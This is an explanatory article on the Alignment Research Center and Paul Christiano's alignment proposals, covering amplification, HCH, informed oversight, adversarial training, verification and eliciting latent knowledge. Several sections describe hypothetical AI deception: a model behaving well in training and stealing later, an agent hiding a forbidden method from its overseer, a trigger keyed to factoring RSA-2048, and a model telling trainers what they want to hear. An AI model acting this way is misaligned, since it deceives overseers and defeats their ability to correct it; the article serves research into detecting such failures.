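# How the Alignment Research Center moved from working around opaque models to explaining them formally

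## The premise in question, and the organisation that held it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit that does theoretical research on how to make advanced machine learning systems act in human interests. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had led alignment research at the AI company OpenAI, founded it in 2021. In his earlier proposals, he assumed that nobody would be able to read these systems and tried to make them safe anyway. ARC now focuses on formally explaining what happens inside neural networks. This seems to reverse the original premise that alignment can proceed without understanding trained models, but whether it does depends on what that premise meant, since it can be read in more than one way.

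### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers that encode, say, a sentence, combines them with a large store of other numbers called weights, and produces numbers that encode a reply. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on an example, scores the output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. It repeats this step an enormous number of times, a procedure called gradient descent. Developers write the procedure and choose the score, but they don't choose the weights or write the method the finished network uses to arrive at its answers. That method exists only as a pattern across the weights, and the largest models have trillions of them.

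An opaque model is a trained network whose behaviour anyone can observe but nobody can explain from its weights. Christiano gives the example of testing a current language model on mathematics problems drawn at random from some simple family. Counting how many it solves is easy and reliable, but nobody can get the same figure by analysing the arithmetic inside the model, so the only way to learn how well it does is to run it. Size is only part of the problem. In January 2026 ARC's Jacob Hilton posted a collection of networks described as "uninterpreted", each with fewer than 1,500 parameters, according to GreaterWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a dated index of posts about the organisation.

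A person who does not know why a network works also does not know which changes in its circumstances would stop it working. This would be an inconvenience in most software, but it is worse in a system with a great deal of power.

### Trying to do what we want

Christiano's *AI alignment* describes the problem as building machines that "faithfully try to do what we want them to do". This is usually called intent alignment, and it depends on what a machine tries to do rather than how competent it is. An assistant that books the wrong flight because it confused two time zones is incompetent, but its intent is fine. One that books a bad flight because training rewarded it for completing bookings quickly is misaligned, even if it is good at booking flights.

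Christiano knows this is a narrow target. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from August 2019, he guessed that failures of alignment would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%, though he called the number made up. He was counting only cases where people try to build a system that does what they want and the system isn't even trying to do it, which leaves out most of what people normally worry about with AI.

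In the same conversation he separated two difficulties. The first is that a trainer may have no test for whether an output was correct, and so cannot select for correct outputs. Someone who cannot judge a plan for a power grid, for example, cannot reward the good plans. The second is that, even if the trainer knows exactly what correct behaviour looks like, a model can behave correctly for the wrong reasons and pass every test that a trustworthy model would pass.

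Deceptive alignment is the extreme case of behaving well for the wrong reasons. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it recognises that it is being trained, and stops when it believes training is over. Suppose a company trains a model to keep its accounts, and training leaves the model with an aim the company never intended. If the model can recognise a practice ledger and work out that stealing from it would lead to retraining, it will keep the practice ledgers perfectly and steal later, when it judges that nobody can correct it. Gradient descent does not correct this, because it adjusts the weights according to scored outputs, and an honest model and a deceptive one produce the same outputs on the practice ledgers.

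The score can also mislead for simpler reasons. Christiano grants that training on a reward yields only a model that scores well on inputs like those in training. Such a model may not want the reward, or anything else its trainers would recognise from the outside. In 2019 he treated deceptive alignment as an open empirical question. He told AI Impacts that the things that would change his mind included a first case of an AI being nice in order to "stab you in the back later", despite modest efforts to prevent it.

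### The 2016 argument for starting early

In November 2016, before anyone had invented the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), Christiano argued that work on these problems need not wait, because existing methods might produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across the whole range of mental work. He called such a system prosaic, meaning that it would replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. A large neural network might reproduce fast, intuitive human thought. If it were combined with short-term and long-term memory and an attention mechanism, and the whole system were trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system towards whatever earns a numerical reward, the result might think at a human level. Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%. His main evidence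 was that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against approaches that first tried to work out how thinking works. In 2026, he judged his sketch a good description of that year's AI.

Such a system would be a danger because reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate, and nobody knows how to calculate "what the owners would want". Christiano's example was an automated company whose reward is its own profit. A strong enough system would beat human firms at making widgets, but also at lobbying governments and at extortion. The shareholders collect the gains as long as they control the hardware and the reward, and the law can restrain the company as long as it is stronger than the company, but neither condition has to last. Everyone could agree to run only handicapped systems that people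 can still control, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and with very powerful systems a few defectors might quickly overtake the majority who kept to it.

This is a reason to worry, but the reason to start work at once came from the definition of prosaic AGI, which rules out deep surprises. Researchers in 2016 therefore had only details left to learn, such as which architecture, optimisation method and auxiliary training goals the system would use. The alignment proposals of the time hardly depended on those details. They were missing ideas that people needed before they could write even outline code. Christiano thought that having the finished system to work with might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but would not supply those ideas.

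He also put an upper bound on how much ignorance of the details could slow the research. Suppose that the right approach to alignment is completely different for each way the details might turn out, and that the most likely way has probability *p*. A researcher who prepares only for that case does useful work with probability *p*. Someone who knew the details in advance would waste no effort, so knowing them speeds up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*. If the most likely case has a probability of 40%, the factor is 2.5, which is a poor reason to wait. The bound assumes that researchers have a fair idea of the possibilities. It also applies only to the efficiency of the research, not to whether the research can succeed.

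### MIRI's objection

In 2016, Christiano reported that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older non-profit in the same field, thought aligning a prosaic AI system was probably infeasible. In their view, the most likely way to build an aligned AI was to first understand intelligence much more deeply than anyone yet did, and people would be in deep trouble if AGI arrived before that understanding. They saw work on aligning prosaic systems as a distraction from the theory that would help.

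Christiano answered that the claim "nobody can solve this" is very hard to get right, because it covers every solution anyone might ever think of, and that no argument for it was nearly rigorous enough. He added that if MIRI was right, this was worth establishing. It would mean that nobody could catch up on alignment after building AGI, which would leave coordination between developers as the only protection. He thought AI researchers were unlikely to accept that much restraint without strong evidence, which a serious attempt at the problem could provide.

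Christiano told AI Impacts that by 2019 the two sides had debated the matter without much progress. He understood part of MIRI's position to be that doing something right is generally much harder than doing it at all. Another argument was an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced creatures with goals of their own. This did not persuade Christiano, who thought that people trying to breed animals somewhat smarter than humans could also breed them to be friendly and docile. According to the interviewers' summary, MIRI thought his proposals merely hid the core difficulty of alignment, while he was not yet convinced that there was one.

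His optimism rested largely on a hunch about algorithms. He said that most cleanly stated problems turn out to be either provably impossible or solvable within a hundred years of effort, often within one or ten, and that few are possible but extremely hard. This is a base rate from theoretical computer science, and it applies to alignment only if alignment can be stated cleanly, which was much of what the two sides disagreed about. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that people would solve AI safety on paper in advance, but conceded that a perfectly scalable method, one that turns an arbitrarily sophisticated AI into an equally sophisticated aligned one, might not exist.

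On this account, MIRI wanted a general theory of intelligence first, which is different from an understanding of one particular trained network. A person could have such a theory and still not understand a given set of weights, or could learn to understand the weights without the theory. The dispute over prosaic AI therefore doesn't address how to understand a particular network, which is central to ARC's later work.

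### Three readings of the premise

Splitting the premise into three claims helps keep these apart. The division is this reference's own, and neither Christiano nor MIRI used it.

1. Research can proceed before anyone knows how advanced AI will think (the early-start reading).
2. A training scheme can be safe although no human understands the trained model (the unread-model reading).
3. A scheme can be safe using the model's inputs and outputs alone (the behaviour-only reading).

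The 2016 argument supports only the early-start reading. Someone who is certain that safety requires interpreting trained models can accept every step of the argument and start building interpretability tools today.

The unread-model and behaviour-only readings are distinct, though easy to confuse because people don't understand the model on either reading. A scheme can use a model's weights even if no person ever understands them. Computers already check mathematical proofs far too long for anyone to read, and a program might similarly check a network's internals for some property and report a result that people have grounds to trust. Such a scheme would support the unread-model reading but would not be evidence for the behaviour-only one.

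Deceptive alignment is the obvious problem for the behaviour-only reading. If a trustworthy model and a treacherous one give the same outputs on every input the trainer can produce, no method that looks only at outputs can tell them apart. A defender can reply that the trainer should produce inputs so like a real opportunity for treachery that the treacherous model acts on them. That might work for a while, but the trainer would have to stay better at faking situations than the model is at detecting fakes, even though it is the model that keeps getting cleverer.

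Christiano does not seem to have relied on the behaviour-only reading even before ARC existed. The 2019 summary by AI Impacts describes him as optimistic, where MIRI was pessimistic, about three techniques for making sure that a trained model pursues the aim its trainers intended. Adversarial training searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves and trains the misbehaviour away, and its simplest form needs only the model's outputs. Verification means proving that a model will never do a certain thing, and interpretability means working out what its internal parts compute. Both require access to the model's internals. Verification could in principle work without any human understanding the model, which is what most interpretability researchers aim for. The summary mentions the techniques only in a line, so it is unclear how much he was counting on verification or interpretability.

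### ARC from its founding to 2026

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session that spring, he said he had left largely because he wanted to work on conceptual and theoretical issues. The method of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) follows from that preference. Its researchers reject an algorithm as soon as they can describe any plausible way it would eventually fail, which lets them discard most ideas without building anything. ARC acknowledges that this may rule out strategies that would have worked because of some structure in realistic models. The rule also makes the unread-model reading much harder to satisfy, because a scheme that copes with nearly every opaque model still fails if somebody can plausibly describe one that defeats it.

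- 2016 to 2019: Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017, developed schemes for training opaque models safely. The best known is amplification, in which a person judges a model's work with the help of many copies of a trained assistant.
- April 2021: Posting as paulfchristiano (2021), in *Announcing the Alignment Research Center*, he introduced a non-profit for intent alignment whose staff was "just me" for the time being. He saw a good chance of big improvements in alignment within a few years, and of leading laboratories putting them into practice.
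- December 2021: ARC published its first technical report, on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it believes.
- November 2022: A paper on formalising the "presumption of independence" marked the turn to explanations. ARC has since described its focus as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification.
- September to December 2023: ARC had also housed a team under Beth Barnes that tested what models such as GPT-4 could do if they acted on their own. The team announced on 19 September that it would leave, and on 4 December it became a separate non-profit under the name METR. ARC kept the theoretical work.
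- April 2024: The US Commerce Secretary named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). He stayed on when the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. While he was in government Hilton, a set theorist by training who had also worked at OpenAI, became ARC's executive director, the post that MATS's *Jacob Hilton*, a profile from a research training programme, gives him.
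- August 2026: On the 4th Christiano announced his return to ARC, this time as executive director. The Alignment Research Center then had five full-time researchers, himself and Hilton among them. He remained a part-time adviser to the government centre, and in September he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

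## The first approach: an overseer stronger than the model

Before he founded ARC, Christiano mainly proposed to deal with the opacity of trained models by improving the judge that evaluates them. A trainer can reward only work they can judge, and this limits training more as models improve. But if the judge improves as fast as the model and always knows somewhat more, it should be able to detect any attempt to deceive it, and no unaided person has to read the model's weights.

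### Doing what an overseer would approve of

Most early work on AI safety assumed that advanced systems would have goals, and asked how to give them good ones. Christiano instead proposed what he calls approval-directed behaviour. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

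In chess, an agent with the goal of winning plays whatever move leads to a win, including moves whose point Hugh would never see. Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think best, so it plays worse. An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so Arthur can do no better than the weaker of the two.

In exchange, Hugh gets a system that fails less severely. If he is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur's work becomes slack, and Hugh will probably notice. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because its owners would interfere with the goal if they found out. *Act based agents* points out that a system needs only a very vague understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. An approval-directed agent can also change its own reasoning or accept a new overseer whenever the present overseer approves, so early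 design mistakes need not become permanent.

Hugh's ratings have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh always rates the best option 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. To make Arthur take the risk seriously, Hugh has to rate a crossing that ends in a collapse far below a needless detour.

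A more worrying possibility is that Arthur, searching through enough options, finds one whose description misleads Hugh into rating it highly. Christiano replied that Arthur should seek approval for single actions, which leave less room for manipulation than whole plans, and that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that generates the options. His answer depends mostly on the second point, which requires a stronger Hugh, as does answering the complaint about chess.

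*Approval directed agents* lists several ways to get an overseer stronger than the model. The rating from Hugh, the human overseer, is hypothetical, so Arthur, the model, can predict how Hugh would rate an action if he had powerful computers, many assistants, hindsight and a very long time to think. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second and Hugh can, hypothetically, think in depth about each, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh. Arthur could also advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, or act as the overseer of its own successor.

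### Amplification and distillation

Iterated amplification turns that last suggestion into a training procedure. The standard illustration is a personal assistant.

1. A person, H, trains a model, A₀, to do an assistant's work exactly as H would do it. A₀ has no abilities that H lacks, but it runs much faster and H can make many copies.
2. H takes on a harder job with the copies' help. One copy finds a time for the client's meetings, another orders lunch, another balances the budget, and H combines the results. This step is amplification. The team is slow and expensive, but it makes better decisions than H could alone.
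3. H trains a new model, A₁, to produce directly what the team would have produced. This step is distillation, and it makes the team's ability cheap to run.
4. H forms a new team with copies of A₁, the team trains A₂, and the cycle repeats.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way. Its neural network proposed moves, and a search procedure ran the network many times to explore what might follow, then chose better moves than the network would have picked alone. Training the network to predict those choices made the next search stronger. Unlike Go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner, Christiano's scheme relies on a person to decide how to divide each job and whether the pieces fit together.

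The group that the model imitates can grow very fast. Suppose A₀ is useless, H uses two copies of the latest model in each round, and every imitation is perfect. The model imitates one person after the first round, three after the second and seven after the third. After *n* rounds it imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is more than a billion after thirty rounds. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method as a way to build up a training signal for problems too complicated for a person to judge directly, by combining solutions to easier subproblems.

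Christiano had published an earlier version, ALBA, with outline code. The code was meant to take a person and a number of rounds and return an agent aligned with that person but much smarter. Its learning step was a placeholder for a transparent algorithm that combined imitation with reinforcement learning, and the program would not work until somebody supplied one.

In January 2016 he also named the ideal that the cycle approaches. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a person who answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they had the machine too. Suppose someone asks Hugh whether a city should build a tram line. He might ask his machine how many people would ride it and what it would cost. Each question goes to a copy of Hugh, who can put further questions to other copies. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise specification anyone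 had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

Nobody can run HCH itself, so Christiano defined versions that might be possible to run. In one, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting the same algorithm's predictions. In another, called max-HCH, a reinforcement learner searches for the answer that a person would rate highest after consulting max-HCH. Neither version can be more capable than its learning algorithm. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCH could probably match its algorithm's full ability, but the prediction version probably could not.

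### Why nobody would need to read the model

The best argument for the scheme is an induction. At the start, H is stronger than the model, because the model can at most imitate H. Now suppose some later model is trustworthy. A team of H and many copies of that model is stronger than any one copy, and should be just as trustworthy, since each member does only what a careful assistant would do. That team trains the next model. So at every step a trusted overseer trains a weaker model, and the overseer only needs to be slightly stronger. A trainer who wanted to give a system the right goal for all time, by contrast, might need to evaluate the entire future of the universe.

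If the induction holds, the trained model's opacity is no longer a problem for people. If someone has to understand what the model is thinking, the team can, since it becomes more capable as the model does. H might never understand any model beyond the earliest ones.

Unlike many safer-sounding proposals, the scheme also offers a prospect of competitiveness. The final product is an ordinary model trained in an unusual way, so it should cost about as much to run as any other. The overseer can be expensive as long as the trainer consults it rarely. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the model, for example, the trainer can afford ratings for fewer than one in ten of the model's actions.

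The induction works only if distillation preserves alignment, amplification preserves alignment, and at least some people, given unlimited time, memory and assistants like themselves, could solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. A non-profit called Ought set out to gather evidence on the last two conditions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, challenged distillation. He accepted that an exact imitation of a person would be as well aligned as the person, but not that a reinforcement learner maximising the person's approval would be, because it might find ways to win approval that the person would never have endorsed. Christiano wanted to allow reinforcement learning because competitors would use it. Yudkowsky's overall complaint in 2018 was that he could see no concrete setup in which all the parts worked together. Each of Christiano's answers seemed to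 him to settle one difficulty and make another worse.

Other critics doubted that the induction was well defined. It assumes a model can stay aligned as its abilities grow, but a reward that matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances may stop matching it once a system is powerful enough to create extraordinary ones. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* adds that an analysis of amplification would have to model people as agents with limited computing power, and that no existing model of such agents makes a scheme like HCH work. Christiano did not claim to have a finished solution, and in *Prize for probable problems* he invited arguments that might "totally kill" his approach. He listed one possibility himself, that amplification could fail for some important parts of cognition.

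### The informed oversight problem

Christiano himself had found a gap in the induction in March 2016. The induction assumes that a stronger overseer can tell good work from bad, but a weaker agent can learn things from doing the work that the overseer does not know. The informed oversight problem is how to reward the agent correctly in that situation.

His everyday example is an agent that has to paint original pictures. If the agent copies an obscure work, it knows which one, but the overseer would have to search every picture ever made to find it. The overseer may therefore miss the copying even if it is the better artist.

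The toy model isolates the gap in knowledge. Let O be a function that scrambles any string into a random-looking one, so that anybody can compute O but nobody can run it backwards. The agent receives a string x and must answer with a string y for which O(y) begins with x, which the overseer can check by computing O(y). But the answer's true value is zero if the agent made it in a forbidden way, by choosing some string z and answering y = O(zxx), where zxx is z followed by two copies of x.

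An honest agent tries strings at random until one passes. If x is ten binary digits long, about one string in 1,024 will pass. A cheating agent chooses a z, computes y = O(zxx), and checks whether O(y) begins with x. If it doesn't, the agent tries another z. It too needs about 1,024 attempts, each requiring two computations of O. Both agents end up with a random-looking y that passes the check, so the overseer gives both the full reward.

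Greater intelligence doesn't help the overseer here. To catch the cheat from y alone, it would have to find z, which means inverting O. But it can easily catch the cheat if it has a list of the strings on which the agent computed O, because zxx is on the list. Cheating in the toy example neither raises nor lowers the agent's reward, so an agent with some other reason to produce forbidden answers could do so throughout its training.

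Something like this could happen when an agent defends a computer network. The overseer can see every bit that crosses the network and still not know that one harmless-looking sequence gives an attacker access. If only the agent knows this, rewarding it whenever the network looks safe to the overseer teaches it to make the network look safe, whether or not it is safe.

The natural fix is to let the overseer see how the agent reached its answer. This is easy in the toy example, where the agent's relevant thoughts are a short list of queries. In a neural network, the difficulty depends on where the knowledge is stored. If the painter consults an external memory, the overseer can check which pictures it looked up. But if training has stored the properties of a picture in the weights, there is no record to check, and the overseer needs a new technique to extract the knowledge. *Informed oversight*,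 a page on the problem, argues against this fix because it makes the overseer depend on understanding the agent's particular architecture, when a solution should assume as little about the architecture as possible.

Asking the agent to explain itself works in some cases. The same page considers an agent that outputs part of a solved Sudoku puzzle. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but it may find a different solution and be unable to tell whether the agent's fragment belongs to any solution. The agent can show its complete solution, and it will if its reward depends on doing so. But an agent that must produce cat pictures with no hidden messages has no quick way to prove that a picture contains no message, though it could easily prove that one does by revealing the message. The toy model has the same problem. The only short piece of evidence is z, which counts against the agent, so an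 agent trained to maximise its rating has no reason to reveal it.

One response is to reward the agent for information as well as for good answers. But because the agent also chooses the answer, it will then prefer answers that come with a lot to report, whether or not they are the best. Another response is to make the agent draw its strings from a source of randomness that the overseer can verify. That solves the problem in the toy model, but it does little for a painter or a network defender, whose work isn't supposed to be random.

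The overseer could also refuse to reward anything it does not understand. Christiano objected that an agent trained this way would lose to one without that restriction. Some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and he thought regularities of this kind might be important to intelligent behaviour. Further rounds of amplification might not close the gap, because by the time the overseer understands one such action, the agent could have found more sophisticated ones. Gradient descent puts a great deal of knowledge into a model without recording any reasons for it, and the overseer has to recover that knowledge somehow. It needs to know every particular thing the agent knows, which is harder than being smarter in general.

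### Failures that training never shows

Even a fully informed overseer would rate only what the model does in training, and a deceptively aligned model waits until training is over to misbehave. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* notes that making acceptable behaviour part of the training score guarantees it only on average, and only while the model's circumstances stay the same. In February 2018 Christiano called the difficulty of guaranteeing behaviour in the worst case one of the most likely reasons that aligning prosaic AI might be impossible.

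He limited the target to malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do harm, and set aside failures from mere incompetence. He also assumed an amplified overseer, much smarter than the model, that could recognise a catastrophe from an input and the model's output. The task is then to find a model that never gives an output this overseer would call catastrophic. He thought the three techniques he still favoured in 2019 could help: adversarial training, verification and interpretability, which he called transparency here.

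In adversarial training, a second model, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the first model fail. If it finds none, its search may have been too weak. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* later tested the technique on a language generator that had to avoid injuries in its stories, and gave people a tool to help them find failures in the classifier that screened the generator's output.

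Verification tries to prove that no bad input exists. This normally requires a specification, a formal statement of what counts as bad, and nobody can write one for "catastrophe". The amplified overseer can recognise a catastrophe, but it is a slow process involving people, and a proof needs something more exact. Christiano suggested training a reliable model of the overseer to serve as the specification. This model could be slow because it would never have to run in the finished product. He also suggested using verification once per round of amplification, so that a trusted model of each overseer helps to certify the next. The first model would still need some other basis for trust.

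His third suggestion was verification without a specification. An adversary searches for an input on which the model behaves badly, and a certificate is a proof that this search must fail. The most direct certificate is a list of every possible input, with a check that the model behaves well on each. For inputs of only 300 binary digits, the list would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

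A shorter certificate has to cover many inputs at once, and as a result it also covers cases that no real input produces. Suppose that a network computes two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1, and that *b* is always the negative of *a*. The network does something terrible if *a* + *b* exceeds 1, which never happens because the sum is always zero. But if the certificate records only the range of each number and not the connection between them, it doesn't rule out *a* and *b* both being 1. An adversary playing against it may therefore "attack" with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, although no real input produces those values.

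This widens the set of attacks and makes the adversary's job easier, because it can propose any state of affairs consistent with what the certificate tracks, without finding a real input that produces it. If the adversary still fails, no real input is dangerous, and the certificate can be short. If it succeeds, the danger may be imaginary, as it is here, and somebody must either track more (such as the connection between *a* and *b*) or retrain the model so that it passes. Different proof systems correspond to different ways of widening the set.

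Christiano proposed a form of verification that doesn't need a written specification. It would take a judge that can recognise a catastrophe on real inputs, extend it to imaginary inputs produced by an adversary, and train the adversary against it. The result would no longer be a proof in the usual sense, and he said only that it would have a "subtle statistical interpretation". ARC's later work on low probability estimation grew out of this idea.

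The gain is clearest for a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two very large primes. An ordinary adversary can expose this model only by factoring the number, which is far beyond its ability. With a wider set of attacks, the adversary can propose "the model sees a correct factorisation" without producing one, and the overseer can ask what the model would do next. Researchers call such a description a pseudo-input. The set of pseudo-inputs must not be too wide, because no model would pass if the adversary could propose "the model kills everyone". Whenever a model can behave badly, the adversary must be able to find a pseudo-input that shows it, but a good model must still be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input. Christiano had no general method for choosing a set that met both conditions.

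Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that verification would be practical, because it might need to consult the specification far more often than training does. Christiano thought this was unclear, because if avoiding catastrophe is easy compared with the job the model is learning, checking for it might add little to the work of training.

Christiano illustrated the case for transparency with the example of aliens who use human evolution to breed mathematicians and then give them problems. The mathematicians solve every problem, so the aliens conclude that solving problems is in their nature. If the aliens could read the mathematicians' minds, they might find that the mathematicians work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they could escape.

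Christiano argued that malign failures should be easier to find in this way than other kinds. Gradient descent makes a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something during training. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it must use parts that were active in training, and the model must in some sense have been checking for a chance to act malignly. An overseer could therefore watch the model process its training data, without having to analyse everything it might ever do. He called this discussion extremely subtle and warned that it would be easy to get wrong.

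He expected that understanding a model's thoughts would take someone much smarter than the model, and proposed using the amplified overseer for this. He also warned against using transparency as a filter. If trainers repeatedly find treacherous thoughts and train them away, they may remove only the treachery they can understand. He thought a project that found one potentially catastrophic failure of this kind should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework its methods.

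### What it means to know everything the model knows

By 2019, the main requirement for the overseer had changed from being smarter than the model to knowing everything the model knew. Christiano tried to define this requirement, which he called ascription universality.

The definition compares the beliefs of two systems, A and C. A is a system that answers questions, such as HCH, and its beliefs are the answers it gives. C is any other computation, such as a trained network, which may not answer questions, or may not answer them honestly. Its beliefs are whatever somebody could reasonably attribute to it. If a program outputs 1 when given 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number were not prime, we can attribute to it the belief that 113,327 is prime. If a program plays chess, we can assume it is trying to win and work out what it must believe about the position. Christiano allowed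 every reasonable attribution, because A should do at least as well as all of them. "Reasonable" means roughly that the person making the attribution has not done the hard work themselves. Christiano admitted that this was the least formal part of the definition.

It would be natural to require that A's beliefs be more accurate on every question, but no system could manage that. Even somebody who learns a true fact will revise a few estimates in the wrong direction, and a foolish system sometimes makes a lucky guess. Christiano defined the comparison from the point of view of a third party, a judge. Write E[X] for the judge's estimate of a quantity X, E₁[X] for the estimate of A, and E₂[X] for the estimate attributed to C. Then E₁ dominates E₂, in the judge's eyes, if

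E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitable fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. A suitable fact is roughly one that is simple to state and concerns only finitely many of the beliefs. The vertical bar means "given that".

A dominates C if, whatever the judge learns about what A and C believe, the judge's best guess about X is the judge's best guess at what A thinks about X. Suppose X is whether some software contains a hidden way in for attackers. A puts the chance at 5%, and the judge discovers that C, which wrote the software, in effect puts it at 95%. If A dominates C, the judge must stay at 5%. If C's opinion would still alarm the judge, then the judge thinks C may know something A doesn't, and A does not dominate C. The judge must also give up any private opinion that conflicts with A's, so the condition is very demanding.

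No fixed overseer A could dominate every computation C, because some C will always be more sophisticated than A. Christiano therefore let the overseer grow with the computation and wrote it as A[C]. The family of overseers is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. He wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, much as a general-purpose computer can run any other machine's program with only a modest slowdown.

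An overseer like this would solve informed oversight almost by definition. If it rewards each action according to how good it expects the action to be, and the model always picks the action with the highest reward, then the overseer expects the chosen action to be better than the alternatives. The judge must expect this too, even after learning everything the model believes about the actions. The agent that answers O(zxx) believes that its answer has the forbidden form, so an overseer that dominates it believes this too and withholds the reward. The judge could still be wrong, but Christiano accepted this. People worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen, so a technique that removes their reasons for expecting it resolves the worry, even if it cannot guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

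Christiano distinguished an idealised version from a practical one. In the idealised version, the overseer searches perfectly, so it needs to know only how complex C is. It can try every argument and every z, and it catches the cheat in the toy model without looking at the agent. A real overseer can't search perfectly. It has to recover what gradient descent found in an enormous search, using not much more computation than that search did. It can hardly do this from scratch, so it gets C as a hint. Christiano suggested debates between AI systems, judged by a human, in which the debaters share the model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes along the way) throughout training and can point to individual training examples. He also suggested HCH equipped with interpretability tools.

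In this form, the approach relies on a machine-assisted overseer to understand the trained model, and no longer just tests the model from outside. It therefore fits the one reading of the premise, out of the three, that doesn't require any human to understand the model.

### What was still missing in 2020

Christiano did not think any of his practical versions was plausibly universal without some further mechanism. He worried most about computations that work well for no reason anyone can state. In his example, a program forecasts the stock market well by filling in a large table of numbers according to certain rules. The numbers probably correspond to facts about the world, but the overseer does not know which ones. The overseer would have to search for a translation between the table and the world, and trust it if it explained both why the rules make sense and why the forecasts succeed.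 Christiano hoped that finding the translation would not be much harder than finding the program, but he called the discussion pretty speculative.

Evan Hubinger, another researcher in the field, pointed out that the overseer would have to dominate the whole training process as well as the finished model. The training process might compute when treachery would be advantageous and store the result in the weights as a plain table of responses. Nobody would attribute beliefs to a table, so an overseer could dominate the finished model without learning what the table was for.

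Universality also covers only the information a model has now. The model that would act against its owners once it saw the factors of RSA-2048 may not yet contain the information that it will do so. Detecting it still requires pseudo-inputs, and how to choose them was as open a problem as it had been in 2018.

The ideas that spread best through HCH's enormous tree of human copies may be false or harmful. Christiano proposed having a second, larger HCH inspect each answer three times and suppress it if most of the inspections found a problem. This works against random faults, because if one inspection fails with a small probability *q*, at least two of the three fail with a probability of about 3*q*². It works less well against a question that reliably corrupts whoever considers it.

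Every practical version assumed that an overseer with access to the model's weights could state in English what they encode, but none included a method for doing so. This was the largest gap in the approach, and ARC took up the problem directly in 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge."

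## The second approach: training a model to report what it knows

By 2020 Christiano needed a way to get facts out of a trained model when its overseer could not check them. Until then he had tried to make the overseer strong enough to discover such facts itself. Over the next eighteen months he turned to a more direct idea, training the model to answer questions and looking for a reason to expect honest answers.

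### Facts that nobody can check

In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) considered a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. Trainers can compare the predictions with her words and reward the accurate ones. To predict well, the model may have built a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking. But nobody can check a claim about her thoughts against the thoughts themselves, so trainers cannot simply reward the model for describing them correctly.

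He called information accessible if people can check it using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right also gets this one right. For instance, a model that learns to predict the next day might also predict the next month. Alice's thoughts are probably inaccessible, because a model can predict her speech without the extra machinery for putting her thoughts into words.

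*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes an imaginary world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. A network trained on a few hundred days of planetary positions might accurately predict the planets' paths for many days ahead, but its owners still wouldn't know the law of gravity.

An obvious remedy is to train the model further, rewarding answers about Alice's thoughts that sound plausible and agree with each other. Christiano compared two models that this training might produce, which he called M* and BAD. M* translates the existing picture of Alice's mind into words. BAD predicts which answer the trainers will score most highly and gives that one. A model that understands people can learn to make these predictions, because they can be checked against the trainers' actual scores. Once the model is capable enough, BAD therefore scores at least as well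 as M*. BAD may also be much simpler, since it only replaces the question about Alice with a question about which answer the trainers will prefer.

He expected this to put people at a disadvantage. A company that made every decision by measuring which of two options did better on some easily checked figure would use up its customers' goodwill and let its software decay, because neither loss appears in the figures. People who could ask an AI only about checkable quantities would run their affairs in much the same way, and they might lose to an AI that used everything it knew to pursue its own goal. Such an AI would be dangerous if any one goal that rewards the pursuit of power were accessible, whereas people can do well only if a measure of how well their lives are going is accessible.

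Christiano concluded that neither amplification nor debate was likely to solve alignment on its own, because a model would eventually have some knowledge that no tree of human questions would produce. He still thought amplification was by far the best concrete strategy. He told a commenter that he had not become more pessimistic and was trying to pin down the hard cases.

### Learning the prior

A month later, in *Learning the prior* (paulfchristiano, 2020), he suggested a possible answer. He would search for written background material that would let a person make the predictions, rather than for a network that nobody can read.

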